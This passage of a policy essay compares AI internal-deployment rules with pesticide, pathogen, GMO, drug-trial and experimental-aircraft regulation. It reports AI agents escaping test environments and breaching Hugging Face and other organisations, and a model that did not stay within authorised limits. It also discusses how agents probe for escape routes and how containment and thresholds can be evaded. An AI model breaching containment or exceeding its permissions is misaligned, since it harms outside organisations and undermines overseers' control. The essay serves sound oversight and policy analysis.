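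The EPA can also require a permit for a test below the size threshold, after giving the developer a chance to object, or waive the permit for a larger test. Two cases in the manual show why it needs this power. Field trials of a swimming-pool disinfectant require a permit because people swim in the water, even though few pools are as large as an acre. Anyone who wants to release certain genetically altered or non-native microbes must notify the agency before even a small trial, because microbes can multiply. Under the 1986 chemical bulletin, manufacturers of living microorganisms likewise could not use the small-quantities exemption. An AI model can also multiply, so a small first trial could still lead to a large accident.

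If a trial needs a permit, the permit normally lasts a year. The EPA can allow less pesticide than the company requested, and the company must get the permit amended before it adds a participant. The company must report any adverse effects immediately and submit its data within 180 days after the permit expires.

### Medical tests that never leave the laboratory

The closest parallel to an in-house AI model may be a laboratory-developed test, a medical test that a single laboratory designs, makes and runs. Patients send in samples and get back results, but the laboratory doesn't sell the test itself. Similarly, an AI company can use a private model to build the products it sells without giving customers the model.

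Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wide powers over medical devices in 1976. The FDA maintained that these powers covered laboratory-developed tests, but for decades it mostly chose not to use them on those tests. The early tests were usually simple, and laboratories ran them in small numbers for local patients. A separate law, the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988, covered the quality of the laboratories' work. By the 2010s, large companies were running complicated genetic tests on samples from all over the country under a policy meant for small-scale, local testing.

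In 2015 the FDA published 20 case studies of tests that it thought had harmed patients or could have. The Association for Molecular Pathology, which represents laboratory professionals, disputed its account. Congress considered but didn't pass the VALID Act, which would have created a new system for all such tests. In May 2024 the FDA acted without new legislation, issuing a rule that explicitly included laboratories among possible device manufacturers and phased out the agency's policy of restraint over four years.

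The rule lasted less than eleven months. Laboratory groups sued, and on 31 March 2025 a federal district court in Texas struck it down. Judge Sean Jordan held that a "device" in the statute is a physical product, whereas a laboratory-developed test is a professional service. He also thought that Congress's passage of a separate law for laboratories showed that it did not intend the FDA to regulate their tests as devices. The government did not appeal, and in September 2025 the FDA restored the old wording of its regulation.

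An agency may therefore have no power over in-house use unless the statute clearly grants it. This was one district court's decision, and another judge might have disagreed. But the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that courts must interpret statutes themselves rather than defer to an agency's reading, which makes it riskier for any American regulator to extend an old law to a new activity. A law about AI "products" would be open to the argument that defeated the FDA, because a model used only by its owner looks more like a service than a product. The three state laws are less exposed to this argument because they mention internal use. Even so, New York's regulator would probably face less legal risk in defining "extensive" use than in adding its own requirement for approval before any use begins.

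The European Union dealt with the question in the legislation itself. Article 5 of its 2017 regulation on diagnostic tests treats a device that a hospital or similar institution makes and uses itself as having been put into service. There is no need for the kind of argument about "own use" that surrounds the AI Act. The regulation then excuses the institution from most of a manufacturer's duties, on conditions that include these:

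- It doesn't transfer the device to another legal entity or make it on an industrial scale.
- It works under an appropriate quality management system.
- It explains in its records why no equivalent device on the market would meet its patients' needs, a condition that applies only from the end of 2030.
- It publishes a declaration that identifies the device and confirms that it meets the regulation's general safety and performance requirements, or gives reasons where it does not.
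- It reviews its experience with the device, corrects problems and answers the authorities' questions.

National authorities can inspect the institution and restrict particular types of device. Nobody outside needs to approve the device before its first use.

Most of these conditions would make sense for AI. The public declaration is especially attractive because it would reveal that an internal model exists without revealing how it works. Two conditions would help less. An AI developer could nearly always show that nothing on the market was equivalent, since its unreleased model is often better than anything on sale. The regulation also doesn't define "industrial scale", so the term is about as vague as "extensive" internal use in the American state laws.

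### From 20 researchers to 2,000 staff

Suppose a developer finishes training a model in January, and twenty researchers test it in an isolated environment. In February, one of them takes a bug fix the model wrote and adds it to the company's own software. In March, the developer gives the model access to the internet and the company's main code to make the tests more realistic. More teams start using it in April, and by May it has 2,000 human users and 5,000 agents that write and merge code every day.

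A strict threshold based on purpose, like the pesticide rule on benefit, would apply in February, when the company first used the model's work. A threshold based on permissions would apply in March, and one set at 100 human users in April. All of them would cover the model by May, so the choice of threshold mainly affects the first few months, when the company knows least about what it has built.

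| Threshold | 20 researchers running tests | 2,000 staff and 5,000 agents | An easy way to evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose: the company expects to benefit from the model's output | Below it, if they discard the output | Above it | Call daily work an evaluation and record some scores |
| Scale: more than 100 users | Below it, unless agents count as users | Above it | Split the model into variants, or let many agents share one account |
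| Permissions: the model can reach the internet or change the company's main code | Below it, while the isolation holds | Above it | Give the access to a second system that acts on the model's output |

Purpose is the hardest of these to police, because a company can have two purposes at once. Engineers who use a new model for their work also learn how well it performs. The EPA's approach would help by requiring the developer to prove that it was running planned, monitored tests and to keep separate records for everything else.

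Measuring scale requires a judgment about what to count. If agents count as users, 20 researchers with five agents each make 120 users. Counting models is harder. Kwon and Casper point out that an internal system may call on other AI systems, alter the code they depend on and start training runs, so it can be difficult to say where one system ends and another begins. A regulator could instead measure the computing power a company uses to run the model and all its variants. That would be harder to disguise, but it would measure how much the model was used rather than how dangerous it was.

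Permissions track the hazard more closely, since a model that can't reach anything can do less damage. Stix and colleagues recommend that companies tier access to their most capable internal systems by need, and a regulator could refer to those tiers. But a rule based on permissions has to consider what the model can actually reach as well as what the company meant to allow. The agents in the Hugging Face breach would have stayed below a threshold based on intended permissions until they escaped, and a purpose threshold would have missed them because they were taking a test. Only a limit on scale that counted agents would have applied before the escape.

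It would therefore be safer to copy the structure of the pesticide rule, which exempts a trial from needing a permit only if it meets several conditions at once. A developer could use a new model freely while the trial was small, the model was isolated and the company discarded the model's work. Breaking any of these conditions would end the exemption, and a regulator could also withdraw it in unusual cases. However, most useful models would lose the exemption within weeks. The first duty would therefore have to be light, such as a short notice to the regulator, or companies would have a strong reason to hide ordinary work inside their test programmes.

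### A model that OpenAI decided not to release

According to Reuters, the Wall Street Journal reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. OpenAI reportedly kept the base model, the version that comes out of the main training run, for further training.

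Shelving the release protected customers from the model, but OpenAI could still study it, train it further or let employees use it, and a thief could still steal the weights. A law that applies only from release would cover none of this. Kwon and Casper read a proposed federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, as enforceable only against systems released externally. On that reading, a developer that found a serious fault and cancelled the launch would remove the model from the law's reach just when a regulator had most reason to ask about it.

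Under chemical law, once the research is over, a company may dispose of the leftover chemical as waste, burn it as fuel or react it to make other chemicals for commercial use. If the reaction produces a new chemical, the company generally has to notify the EPA of it. Training a base model further is fairly similar to such a reaction, and an AI law could treat the result as a new model that needs its own assessment. The original weights would still be on the company's servers, and a rule that covers them has to apply to whoever holds the model.

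## Licensing the holder: dangerous pathogens and genetically modified organisms

A 1996 American law required laboratories to register before they sent or received certain dangerous pathogens, but a laboratory that only kept anthrax in a freezer did not have to register. In 2001 somebody mailed anthrax spores to journalists and two senators, and five people died. Congress extended the law to possession the next year. The FBI later concluded that the sender was a scientist at an Army laboratory who had worked with the spores as part of his job.

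AI laws that begin at release have the same gap as the 1996 statute.

### The Select Agent Program

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture jointly run the Federal Select Agent Program. It covers "select agents", which are microbes the government has listed as potentially severe threats, and a separate category of toxins. eCFR's *Select Agents and Toxins* gives the rules for those that endanger people. One list has 36 entries, including Ebola virus, smallpox virus and ricin, and a second has eight that also threaten animals, such as the anthrax bacterium. Holders of the most dangerous entries, called Tier 1, have extra duties.

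Nobody may possess, use or transfer a listed agent without a certificate of registration, whatever the purpose. The main exemption is for diagnostic laboratories that find an agent in a patient's sample, report it, and then destroy it or hand it over. Small amounts of toxin are also exempt, such as up to 1 milligram of botulinum toxin or 1,000 milligrams of ricin. There is no such exemption for live viruses, which can multiply, and the rules also cover genetic material from which someone could produce an infectious virus. Model weights are more like viruses than toxins in this respect, because they can be copied.

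To register, a laboratory states which agents it wants, who will have access, what work they will do and where. The certificate covers one location, named agents and specific activities, for at most three years. The laboratory must appoint a Responsible Official, who has authority to enforce the rules and must be physically present at the site. The laboratory needs approval before it changes anything on the certificate. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's annual report, officials approved 960 amendments in 2024, or about four for each registered organisation. An AI developer would need far more amendments a year than that if every new tool or round of fine-tuning counted as a change.

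The FBI then checks the records of everyone who will have access for legal bars such as a serious criminal conviction. "Access" includes the ability to gain possession, so an employee with a key to the freezer needs approval even if he never opens it. At the end of 2024, 8,902 people had approval. During that year, the FBI identified 18 people whom the law barred from access. For Tier 1 agents, the laboratory must also judge each person's suitability before granting access and monitor it afterwards.

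An AI version of these rules would cover anyone who could copy the weights or change the barriers around a model, including system administrators who never use it. The rules would be harder to apply to AI agents that hold passwords to the company's systems, since an agent has no criminal record to check. They should probably treat an agent's permissions as part of the containment and hold a named employee responsible for them.

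A laboratory must write three plans and test each with a drill at least once a year:

- The security plan sets out how the laboratory prevents theft and unauthorised access. For Tier 1 agents it must include at least three physical barriers, and either guards or police who can arrive within 15 minutes or barriers strong enough to hold until they do.
- The biosafety plan describes the hazards of each agent and the equipment and procedures that contain it.
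- The incident response plan covers theft, release, missing stock, computer breaches, power cuts and storms, among other things.

A registered laboratory still needs separate approval for a few "restricted experiments", such as making a select agent resistant to a drug when the agent isn't known to acquire that resistance naturally and the change could make the disease harder to control. It also cannot keep the products of an unapproved experiment. The programme received two requests in 2024 and approved both. A comparable AI rule could require a developer to get approval before removing a model's guardrails and testing how well it can hack.

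Inspectors may arrive without notice and copy records. They carried out 196 inspections in 2024. The Federal Select Agent Program (2026) issued 164 final inspection reports in 2025, although a 43-day lapse in government funding limited its work. If officials suspend a registration, the laboratory must immediately stop using the agent and secure it. Officials did not suspend or revoke any registrations in 2024.

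### What the programme's figures show

At the end of 2024 the programme had 230 registered organisations, of which 17% were commercial. The total may have fallen since, because changes that took effect in January 2025 removed three species of *Brucella* from the list. These species were among the agents laboratories most often registered with the CDC.

Anyone who loses a select agent or finds that one has escaped must report it immediately. The Federal Select Agent Program counted no thefts, nine losses and 273 releases for 2024. Eight of the losses were record-keeping errors, and the laboratory recovered the agent in the ninth. None of the releases caused an illness. A "release" includes any escape past the innermost barriers and any exposure of a worker, such as a needle-stick, so most of these events stayed inside the building.

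Registered laboratories reported 83 of the 273 releases. The other 190 came from unregistered places and accounted for 876 of the 945 people who received medical monitoring or treatment. Typically, a hospital laboratory opens a sample on an ordinary bench and learns later what was in it. Most exposures therefore happened where people handled something before they knew it was dangerous, and anyone testing a new AI model is in the same position. In January 2024 the government proposed a new duty to report discoveries of select agents (Federal Register, 2024).

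The programme also reports that since 2003, work in regulated laboratories has caused no deaths among laboratory workers and no known illness among the public. This is encouraging, but the programme is itself the regulator, and it doesn't claim that no workers fell ill.

Approval can be slow, which would be a serious problem for AI. Of the seven new registrations that officials approved in 2024, one had been pending since 2019. A developer that waited five years for permission to hold a model would no longer have any use for it.

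### Contained use and deliberate release in Europe

European law on genetically modified organisms depends on whether barriers separate the organism from people and the environment. Work behind such barriers is "contained use", which for microbes falls under a 2009 EU directive, and work without them is "deliberate release", which falls under a 2001 directive. Britain has kept this division since leaving the EU, and its 2014 contained-use regulations also cover larger organisms. Release does not require a sale, so a company that plants its own modified maize in an open field has released it.

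By the same logic, an AI model that can reach the internet would count as released, even if only employees can give it instructions.

The user of a modified microbe assesses the risk and assigns the work to one of four classes, each with a matching level of containment. The table gives the EU's rules for starting work, with a rough suggestion of what each class might mean for AI.

| Class and risk | What the user must do before starting | A possible AI equivalent |
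|---|---|---|
| 1: none or negligible | Notify the authority once about the premises; later class 1 work there needs no new notice | A weak model on the company's ordinary network |
| 2: low | Notify the work; start at once if the premises are already cleared for class 2 or higher, otherwise after 45 days unless the authority objects | A coding model that can't reach anything outside the company |
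| 3: moderate | Wait for written consent, which takes up to 45 days at premises already cleared for such work and 90 days elsewhere | A frontier model with its guardrails on, in an isolated network |
| 4: high | The same as for class 3, with the strictest containment | A frontier model without guardrails, taking hacking tests on separate hardware |

Most of the delay comes with the first use of a building, so the system is quicker than it looks. An AI developer could similarly get its test environment approved once and then run many tests there. Kwon and Casper's objection to fixed assessments would still apply if the developer kept changing the environment, but the directive partly addresses this by requiring users to tell the authority about any change to the work that could significantly affect the risk.

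When it is unclear which class applies, the directive also requires the user to take the stricter precautions until it has enough evidence to persuade the authority that weaker ones would suffice. This is probably the most valuable provision for AI, because nobody knows what a new model can do until it is tested. A developer would start in the strictest plausible class and move down as test results justified it.

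### Biosafety committees and American research policy

The United States has no direct counterpart to the contained-use directive. Instead, since the 1970s, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) has attached biosafety guidelines to its funding for genetic research. An institution that accepts the guidelines must have a biosafety committee of at least five people, two of whom represent the local community and have no other connection with the institution. The committee reviews the risks and containment of proposed experiments, and some experiments may not begin until it approves them.

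A developer could set up such a committee cheaply, and outside members would at least know that a dangerous test was about to happen. However, the institution chooses the members, and the committee has strong reasons to stay on good terms with the researchers whose work it reviews. Such a committee is better suited to routine review than to decisions that the company's next product depends on.

In August 2026 NIH published a draft policy to replace the guidelines (*Request for Comment*, 2026). It would cover all biohazards, reduce paperwork for low-risk research and strengthen the committees. Comments are due by 19 October.

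Policy on the riskiest experiments has been less orderly. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, a new oversight policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that told officials to revise or replace it within 120 days. The order also sought to end federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that makes a biological agent more harmful. In September, Reason (2025) reported that the order's deadlines had passed without a new policy.

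The replacement (United States Government, 2026) came on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. It bars federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, such as making an agent spread more easily or resist treatment, if the consequences for society could be serious. If researchers think their work might be covered, an independent federal body must review it before it can receive funding. If a funded project appears to fall under the ban, they must stop at once. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

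The review body can also audit up to a quarter of the projects whose researchers declared that the policy did not apply. A similar power would be useful to an AI regulator for checking companies that claim to be exempt.

The research that officials have flagged is still on hold. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says the pause will last until agencies have set up the review body, due in mid-October, and issued guidance, due in mid-November.

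The policy deliberately moves from a list of agents to a judgement about risk. Even some scientists who favour tighter rules fear that its vague wording will cause confusion, according to *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), a news summary from the Society of Environmental Journalists. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommends that agencies adopt defined criteria. AI regulators would face the same choice between a clear list that is soon out of date and a general test that people interpret differently.

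The policy also binds only institutions that take federal money for life-science research, and encourages others to follow it. The leading AI developers raise most of their money privately, so a condition on research grants would have little effect on them. The Select Agent Program, whose rules the new policy leaves unchanged, is the better model because it applies to anyone who holds a select agent.

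### A leaking drain and live anthrax

In August 2007 foot-and-mouth disease broke out on a farm in Surrey, in southern England. The virus was a laboratory strain that was no longer circulating in animals. It had come from Pirbright, a few kilometres away, where a government-funded research institute and a vaccine manufacturer, Merial, shared a site.

Investigators concluded that live virus had probably leaked from old, damaged drains between Merial's plant and the site's final treatment tank. Heavy rain brought it to the surface, and construction vehicles seem to have carried it off the site on their wheels. The disease reached eight farms and cost the government about £47 million and the livestock industry perhaps £100 million. People at the site had known for years that the drains needed work, but the organisations involved had not agreed who would pay.

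The environment and farming department, Defra, licensed and inspected the site. Defra was also one of the institute's main customers, so requiring expensive repairs could have delayed the research it was buying or raised its price. An official review by Bill Callaghan recommended moving licensing and inspection to the Health and Safety Executive, an independent safety regulator, which has since taken over inspections. A government that licensed an AI developer's test environment while relying on the developer's models would have a similar conflict of interest.

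In the second failure, Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah, shipped live anthrax spores that it thought it had killed with radiation. The spores were meant for research, such as testing detectors. In May 2015 a company in Maryland found that its sample could still grow. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later counted 575 shipments of live anthrax to 194 laboratories and contractors between 2004 and 2015. Nobody fell ill, but the Defense Department found live spores in 17 of the 33 batches that Dugway had in stock.

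Dugway had tested its spores, but its samples were too small to reliably detect a few live ones. The Select Agent rules exempt dead agents, so the faulty test allowed the spores to be shipped as harmless material, outside those rules.

The government tightened the exemption in 2017. A laboratory must now use a killing method it has validated with data and include a signed certificate with any material it sends on (eCFR). The government can also exclude a weakened strain from the rules, but the exclusion ends if someone restores the strain's virulence.

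AI developers may want an exemption for models trained to refuse dangerous requests. The anthrax case suggests that a regulator should first ask how the developer knows the training worked, and how many times the developer tried to get around it. The exemption should also end if anyone fine-tunes the refusals away.

### AI models that escaped during tests

The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during a test. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests, in incidents dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. One of the models was for internal use. Other cases have involved Meta and Google.

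A permit required only before internal deployment would have come too late to prevent breaches like these. A regulator would normally want test results before granting one, so the developer would have to run the dangerous tests without a permit.

A containment licence would have applied, because a developer would need one from the moment it held the model. Before running a hacking test, the developer would have had to show that the test environment had no route to outside systems, name the people who could alter it, and have a plan for shutting it down. An inspector might well have found a misconfigured network, since checking for one is a more ordinary task than judging whether a model has dangerous goals. The licence would not have guaranteed containment, though, as Pirbright was licensed when virus escaped from the site.

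Companies could reasonably object that this would slow down testing, which is how they discover dangers. A regulator could avoid most of the delay by licensing the facility and letting the developer choose individual tests, requiring separate approval only for tests comparable to the restricted experiments. It could also exempt small models. If the licence made testing much more expensive than ordinary use, companies would have an incentive to test less, so the same containment duties would have to apply to untested models that employees already use.

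### Where AI differs from a pathogen

Officials can list Ebola virus because doctors have seen what it does. A new model has no such history, and its developer may discover a dangerous ability only halfway through a test. A training threshold such as 10^26 operations could serve as a crude substitute for a list, with the European rule on doubtful cases setting the initial level of containment. The threshold would sometimes place a harmless model under expensive containment and would miss a dangerous one trained with less computing power.

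Also, unlike a pathogen, a capable AI agent can look for a way out. The virus at Pirbright escaped because the drains were cracked, and sound drains would have contained it. An agent can try one route after another, as those in the Hugging Face breach did, and may find a weakness that no engineer knew about. Annual drills and inspections are therefore too infrequent for AI. A developer would need skilled people, and probably other models, to try to break the barriers before each serious test, and someone able to cut the connection during the test.

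A laboratory can count its vials, and after a theft or loss it must audit the stocks of the scientist responsible. A stock count would not reveal that someone had copied a model, because the original stays in place. Computers can log each time someone reads or moves the weights, and a cap on outgoing traffic could slow a thief down because the weights make up a very large file. Both measures depend on the company controlling every machine that holds a copy, including any it rents.

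A laboratory that gives up its registration must provide documents proving that it destroyed all its select agents or transferred them to another registered laboratory. An AI developer could delete a model and sign a similar statement, but an inspector could not confirm that nobody had kept a copy.

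## Allowing limited first use: new drugs and experimental aircraft

A licence to hold a frontier model would not settle when employees may start using it. Some evidence about a model comes only from real work, so somebody has to use it before anyone knows whether it is safe. Similarly, drug companies have to give a new drug to a few people to learn how it affects them, and aircraft makers have to fly a new aircraft to learn how it handles. American law lets both start on a small scale and relaxes the limits as evidence builds up.

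### Permission to try a drug on people

A company that wants to test an unapproved drug on people must first send the FDA an investigational new drug application (IND). eCFR's *Part 312—Investigational New Drug Application* (1987) requires this for any experiment in which at least one person receives the drug. It has no exception for a company's own staff, so a manufacturer that tried a pill on ten of its chemists would need an IND. Tests in glassware or on laboratory animals don't need one.

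The application must include:

- a description of the drug and how the company makes it;
- the results of laboratory and animal tests, with the names and qualifications of the people who concluded from them that a trial would be reasonably safe;
- any earlier experience with the drug in humans;
- a plan for the next year, with an estimate of how many patients will take the drug;
- a protocol for each study, which gives the doses, the length of exposure and the monitoring.

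The company must then wait 30 days, unless the FDA clears the trial sooner. If the FDA doesn't object, the trial can begin. This default keeps a slow office from blocking research, but an overworked office may let a bad trial through. The FDA makes an exception for emergency research on patients who can't consent, for example because they are unconscious, which can't begin without its written permission. An AI regulator might do better to copy this exception than the general rule, because the outsiders whom an escaped model could harm haven't consented either.

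Every study also needs approval from an institutional review board, an ethics committee with at least one member from outside the institution. The board continues to review the study while it runs.

Trials of a new drug generally have three phases. Phase 1 usually involves 20 to 80 people and examines side effects as the dose rises. Phase 2 tests whether the drug works, in no more than several hundred patients. Phase 3 includes several hundred to several thousand people and gathers the evidence a company needs to apply for approval to sell the drug.

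The 30-day wait normally applies only to the first application, not to each of the three phases. Once an IND is in effect, a company can begin a new study as soon as it has sent the protocol to the FDA and the ethics board has approved it. The same applies to raising the dose, lengthening the exposure or adding many more people. If a change to a study would remove an immediate hazard, the company can make it first and tell the FDA afterwards. A similar arrangement would suit AI fairly well, because a developer could notify the regulator of each expansion and proceed without waiting for a reply.

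Such a system depends on someone being able to stop the trial. FDA's *IND Application Procedures* defines a clinical hold as an order to delay a proposed trial or suspend one that is under way. The FDA can impose a hold without proving that the drug is dangerous, such as when the application has too little information to assess the risk or the researchers lack the right qualifications. The agency normally tries to resolve the problem with the company before imposing a hold, unless patients face an immediate and serious risk.

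The head of the FDA division that reviews the drug can order a hold by telephone and must explain it in writing within 30 days. The company may not give the drug to anyone new, and patients already taking it should normally stop. If the company sends a complete answer to the FDA's concerns, the agency has 30 days to reply. The trial stays on hold until the FDA replies, even if the deadline passes, whereas a new trial can start if the FDA doesn't respond.

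The rules also bar a company from commercially selling or test marketing a drug during a trial, and from unduly prolonging the trial once the company seems to have enough data to apply for approval. Without similar rules, an AI developer could keep a model in "trial" indefinitely while profiting from its work.

As of June 2026, the regulation's provisions on waiting, protocol changes and holds had not changed since at least 2010. The evidence used to support applications is changing more. In April 2025 the FDA announced a plan to phase out its animal-testing requirement for monoclonal antibodies, which are laboratory-made versions of immune system proteins, in favour of methods such as tests on human cells. A 2006 trial of one such antibody had shown that animal tests can be badly misleading.

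### The TGN1412 trial

TGN1412 was an antibody that activates certain immune cells. The German company TeGenero hoped it would treat leukaemia and autoimmune diseases. Monkeys had tolerated weekly doses of 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight for four weeks (Attarwala, *TGN1412*, 2010). TeGenero chose 0.1 milligrams per kilogram for the first human volunteers, one five-hundredth of the monkeys' dose.

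The trial began in London at 8 a.m. on 13 March 2006. *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006) describes it from the intensive care unit that treated the volunteers. Eight healthy men received infusions ten minutes apart, six of the drug and two of salt water. Within 90 minutes, all six men given the drug had a severe inflammatory reaction. Within 16 hours, they were in intensive care with failing lungs and kidneys. All six survived, but Brown (2018) reports in *Revisiting CD28 Superagonist TGN1412 as Potential Therapeutic for Pediatric B Cell Leukemia* that one lost his toes and most of his fingers.

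Attarwala and Brown say that the first volunteer was already ill when staff gave the drug to the sixth and last. The clinical report suggests that staff had very little warning, if any. The earliest severe headache began 50 minutes after an infusion, and the sixth man received the drug about an hour after the first. If staff had waited two hours after the first infusion, they would probably have harmed only one person.

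The dose was wrong because the monkeys were a poor guide to humans. Later laboratory research suggested that a type of human immune cell carries the receptor TGN1412 binds to, but the same type of cell in monkeys does not. According to Brown, the volunteers had received close to the dose that stimulates the immune system most. TeGenero had calculated its seemingly generous safety margin of 500 from the monkey results, so the margin gave little assurance that the dose was safe for people.

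Two bodies had approved the trial, and its papers mentioned the possibility of a cytokine storm, a dangerous surge of immune signals. According to the Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007), the British regulator's medical assessor did not question the use of healthy volunteers, the time between infusions or the plans for handling a cytokine storm. The ethics committee asked sensible questions about payment and screening for tuberculosis, but not about giving infusions to eight people within two hours. It had received an opinion, on TeGenero's own notepaper, that the risk was low.

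The monitoring was also too slow. An outside laboratory analysed blood samples eight hours after the infusions, so the results couldn't help doctors as the men got worse. An AI company that gives a model new permissions in the morning and reads its logs the next day has a similar delay.

That December, an expert group led by Gordon Duff made 22 recommendations (Day, 2006, *Duff's report calls for changes in way drugs are tested*). One of them, already in the group's interim report, was that researchers in trials like this one should give the first dose to one person and wait long enough for a reaction to appear before treating anyone else (Pharmafile, *Tighter safeguards proposed for high-risk clinical trials*). The Royal Statistical Society also wanted each protocol to justify the interval between volunteers and state how long safety results would take to arrive.

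Researchers also changed how they choose the first dose of a risky drug. They now often start from the "minimum anticipated biological effect level", the smallest dose they expect to have any effect in humans. *Immunocytokines in cancer* recommends this as the main method for drugs that strongly stimulate the immune system, since harm can rise very steeply with the dose. Brown reports that TGN1412 caused no such flood of immune signals when researchers retested it, starting from a dose 1,000 times lower.

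A low first dose can't reveal every danger. In a French trial of a nerve-pain drug, one volunteer died and five suffered serious injuries. The law firm VBB's *EMA Revises Guideline on Risk Identification and Mitigation* (2017) says the trial prompted Europe to revise its guidance. The European Medicines Agency's *Revised guideline on first-in-human clinical trials* (2017) announced advice on when to stop a trial and when to move to the next dose.

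Harm can also appear long after the first dose. Fialuridine, an antiviral drug, seemed safe for the liver in 43 patients who took it for two or four weeks. In a later trial, a patient developed liver failure in the 13th week. Researchers stopped the drug for everyone, but others still fell ill. Five patients died and two needed liver transplants, according to *Beyond Body Weight*.

### A starting dose for an AI model

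A company could limit the first use of a new AI model in at least four ways. The figures below are only illustrations.

| Limit | Cautious start | A later step | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Five engineers, with one agent each | A whole department | One agent may be enough to cause serious harm |
| Permissions | The model suggests code and an engineer decides whether to use it | The model adds code to the company's software itself | Engineers may approve code they haven't read properly |
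| Length of task | Ten minutes | A day without supervision | A model could spread harmful work over several short tasks |
| Network access | None | A short list of approved addresses | The isolation may fail |

Network access probably matters most to the safety of people outside the company, because it determines whether an accident can affect them. The number of users matters less than the number of patients does in a drug trial. A drug that harms each person separately can harm only ten people in a trial of ten, but one AI agent that reaches the internet could affect thousands of people who have never heard of it.

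An AI developer could make a mistake much like TeGenero's. It may reason that because its previous model worked for months with access to all the company's code, a new model will be safe with slightly less access. The previous model corresponds to the monkeys in TeGenero's tests. If the new model can find security flaws that the old one couldn't, the old one's good record is little evidence of how the new one will behave. It would be safer to consider what the new model could do with each permission and start it with less access than it would need to do serious damage.

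AI developers could also stagger the first use of their agents, as drug trials stagger the first doses. OpenAI had about 1,200 agents running in the test that led to the Hugging Face breach, which is rather like dosing all the volunteers at once. A developer could run one agent, have someone read its complete logs, and only then start another ten. This would take much less time than in medicine, because an agent can do a lot of work in an hour. The right gap would depend on how long it takes to review the work, so a company that speeds up its agents without speeding up the review would need longer gaps.

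But limited use reveals less about an AI model than a small dose does about a drug. People who take a little of a toxic drug often show mild symptoms, which warn researchers to stop. Testing a model without network access doesn't show what it would do with that access, and good behaviour under tight limits may mean only that the model had no opportunity to misbehave. Each new permission is therefore partly a new experiment. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017) describes early drug development as reducing uncertainty step by step, and the agency asks companies to state how uncertain they are and how the trial will deal with that uncertainty. An AI developer could do the same before each step, and name the events that would make it stop.

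The fialuridine deaths suggest another difficulty, which is that stopping a model doesn't undo its work. If a model has spent three months adding code to a company's software, any flaws it introduced will remain after the company shuts the model down. The company would need a record of the model's changes and a way to undo them.

### Flying an untested aircraft

An experimental certificate allows someone to fly an aircraft that hasn't met the ordinary safety standards. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues these certificates for listed purposes, which include research, showing that a design complies with the rules, training crews, market surveys, exhibitions and air racing. Amateurs also use them to fly aircraft they have built at home. Someone who plans an experiment must tell the FAA the purpose, the approximate number of flights or amount of time needed, and the location.

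Federal flight rules (14 CFR 91.305 and 91.319) then restrict the flying:

- Flight tests must take place over open water or sparsely populated areas, with light air traffic.
- The aircraft must stay in an area assigned by the FAA until its operator has shown that it is controllable at its normal speeds and has no hazardous characteristics.
- It may not carry people or goods for payment.
- The pilot must tell everyone on board, and the control tower, that the aircraft is experimental.

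An experimental aircraft must stay within an assigned area until its operator has shown that it can be flown safely, so a builder who finds a problem has to stay there longer. The FAA also commonly requires at least 25 or 40 hours of test flying for a home-built aircraft. An AI regulator could similarly keep a model on an isolated network until its developer had shown, over a minimum amount of work, that staff could stop the model and that it stayed within its permissions.

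The rules for experimental aircraft protect outsiders better than drug law does. The FDA reviews an investigational new drug application (IND) mainly to protect the trial's volunteers, who learn about the risks, agree to them and can leave. The application must address the drug's environmental effects or claim an exemption, but the grounds for putting a phase 1 trial on hold don't explicitly include danger to anyone outside it. People under a flight path haven't agreed to the risk, so aviation law protects them by keeping the aircraft at a distance instead.

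Hugging Face didn't choose to take part in OpenAI's test either, so aviation is the better guide to where a company should first run a model. But an AI model is harder to isolate than an aircraft. An aircraft over the desert needs time to reach a city and carries limited fuel, while a model with an open internet connection can reach outside systems almost immediately. The nearest equivalent to a desert is a separate network with copied or invented data, which makes the model less useful to the company.

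The aviation rules can also fail when an experimental aircraft flies near a crowd. In September 2011 a modified wartime fighter crashed at an air race in Reno, Nevada, killing its pilot and ten people on the ground. It was flying under an experimental certificate that permitted racing. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents, found that major modifications the owner had not documented or properly tested contributed to the crash. An AI developer that fine-tuned a model after testing it and then gave it internet access would be taking a similar risk.

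### Should governments approve AI models as they approve drugs?

Drug-style approval would put the burden of proof on the developer. A company that must show its product is safe has a reason to do experiments it might otherwise skip, and the regulator can refuse permission before anyone comes to harm. *Certified Safe* (2024) calls for "earnest consideration" of such a system for frontier AI, though it also lists preparations that governments should seriously pursue first. The paper notes that the FDA had approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI by May 2024. Those devices have specific medical uses, which makes them much easier to test than a model that writes software, does research and can break into computers.

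*An FDA for AI?*, by Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell (2024), is more sceptical about simply copying the system. They define approval regulation as required experiments combined with a government licence that depends at least partly on those experiments. They find that frontier AI fits this badly because the product is hard to define, its harms are deeply uncertain, its risks can spread, and many organisations may take part in building and using it. They don't reject approval altogether, and think better tests and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could make it more workable.

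Some of these objections are stronger than others when applied to rules for internal use. A changing product is a greater problem inside the company, where staff may alter a model daily. But the FDA doesn't expect a drug's production method to be final when a trial starts, and it asks for complete specifications only at the end of the investigation. An AI regulator could likewise permit a range of uses and ask the developer to notify it when it went beyond them.

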